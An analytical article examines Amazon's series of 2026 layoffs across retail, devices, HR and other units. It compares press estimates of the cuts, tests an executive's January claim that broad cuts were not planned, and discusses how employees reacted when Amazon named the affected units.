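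The American Bazaar, a US news site, mentions the robotics cuts in its report on Selling Partner Services, which supports the independent merchants who sell through Amazon. Schlosser (2026) reports in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* that 49 of the people in the August layoffs worked in one building in Bellevue. They ranged from entry-level engineers to a vice-president of legal.

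In early October, Amazon named only its Stores unit. The cuts reached customer service, marketplace support and engineering in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026). A notice for about 95 jobs in Washington state became public in November and could easily have been mistaken for another round of layoffs. Bishop (2026) reports in *Filing* that a spokesperson confirmed the jobs were part of the retail cuts Amazon had already announced.

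The devices unit received the most direct explanation. Quasim (2026) reports in *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* that Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice-president there, told staff in an internal message that the decision followed a thorough review of the unit's structure. Employees got texts and emails early that morning. Amazon didn't say which products would lose staff.

Estimates of the December job cuts differ. *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Reuters' source said fewer than 1,000 people, while GeekWire wrote of a few hundred. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) puts the number at about 300. All three can be right, because "fewer than 1,000" is only an upper limit.

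Amazon's December disclosure is also easy to overstate. Amazon confirmed that most of the cuts were in retail, e-commerce and human resources, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). Betz can be read as saying that Amazon also confirmed Kindle, books and Amazon Business, but EconoTimes attributes those names to Reuters' source. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the layoffs only after Reuters asked.

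### Testing "That's not our plan"

Galetti had said in January that Amazon did not plan to make broad cuts every few months, and as of early December it had not done so. The four rounds with published figures add up to fewer than 2,400 jobs. If robotics, Selling Partner Services and AGI each lost 500 people, which is probably a high guess, the total would be about 3,900. That is about a quarter of the January round, spread over ten months, and about 1.2% of the roughly 320,000 corporate employees who remained.

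"Broad" could also refer to how many parts of the company a round of layoffs reaches. The December cuts are the best candidate, since they affected several retail businesses and human resources at once. But it would be a stretch to call the December cuts a broad reduction, because they eliminated at most 0.3% of corporate jobs, compared with 4.6% in January.

The cuts were nevertheless frequent, with seven sets between March and December, or about one every six weeks. By summer, someone who had understood Galetti to mean that layoffs were over would have felt misled, although she had said that every team would keep making adjustments. In May, a Reddit user who reported losing an Amazon job in April guessed that the company was now cutting "in small batches" instead of one massive round. Nobody has verified the user's identity, but the guess is a fair description of the year's cuts.

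An employee who took the reassurance literally on 28 January would have been right to relax a little, because the average risk over the rest of the year was much lower than on that day. Employees in the retail business had less reason to relax, since it lost people in May, early October and December.

A complete list of January's teams would not have helped much with this. Retail and human resources were both on the Pippin list and both lost people again, so appearing on a list did not mean that a unit's cuts were finished. Robotics and AGI are missing from the retellings of that list, and both lost people later. Employees could have drawn the wrong conclusion from either fact. (The lack of an official list may have confused later reporting too. Human Resources Director includes AGI among the units cut in January, possibly because it mixed that round up with July's.)

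### How staff reacted when Amazon named a unit

Amazon named a unit, Selling Partner Services, in its later cuts in May, but there is little sign that this settled much. The Reddit discussion that The American Bazaar quotes still included the guess about small batches, so at least one reader was unsure what the company was doing. A program manager who had worked on the marketplace side wrote of being "honestly relieved" to go, but because of the stress of the job, not because of how Amazon announced the cuts.

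The October cuts are more informative. Amazon confirmed that they were mainly in Stores, but that unit runs the whole shopping website, and its employees still wanted to know which parts had lost people. They posted about it on Slack, and the messages, which some of those affected shared with Reuters, suggested that customer service and selling partner services were among the divisions involved. Even though Amazon had named the unit, staff were gathering the same sort of information that had gone into the Pippin list nine months earlier. This fits the arithmetic above, in which naming a very large unit gives its members little information.

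Neither case shows how people would have felt if Amazon had not named the unit. Comparing either with January would not help, because the later rounds were at most a sixteenth of the size where figures exist, and a calmer reaction could reflect the smaller cuts. Amazon also named these units in statements to journalists, which some of its staff may never have read.

Amazon's daily Connections survey could help answer this. For employees in Stores teams that lost nobody in October, the company could measure how answers changed after it named the unit, then compare that change with the change among similar employees elsewhere. If naming a large unit mostly alarms the people in it, the Stores employees' answers should have worsened more. However, people may not answer the survey honestly, and worse answers could also reflect sympathy for colleagues who had lost their jobs. A better test would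 compare two similar units with similar cuts, only one of which Amazon named, but no published account of the 2026 layoffs describes such a pair.
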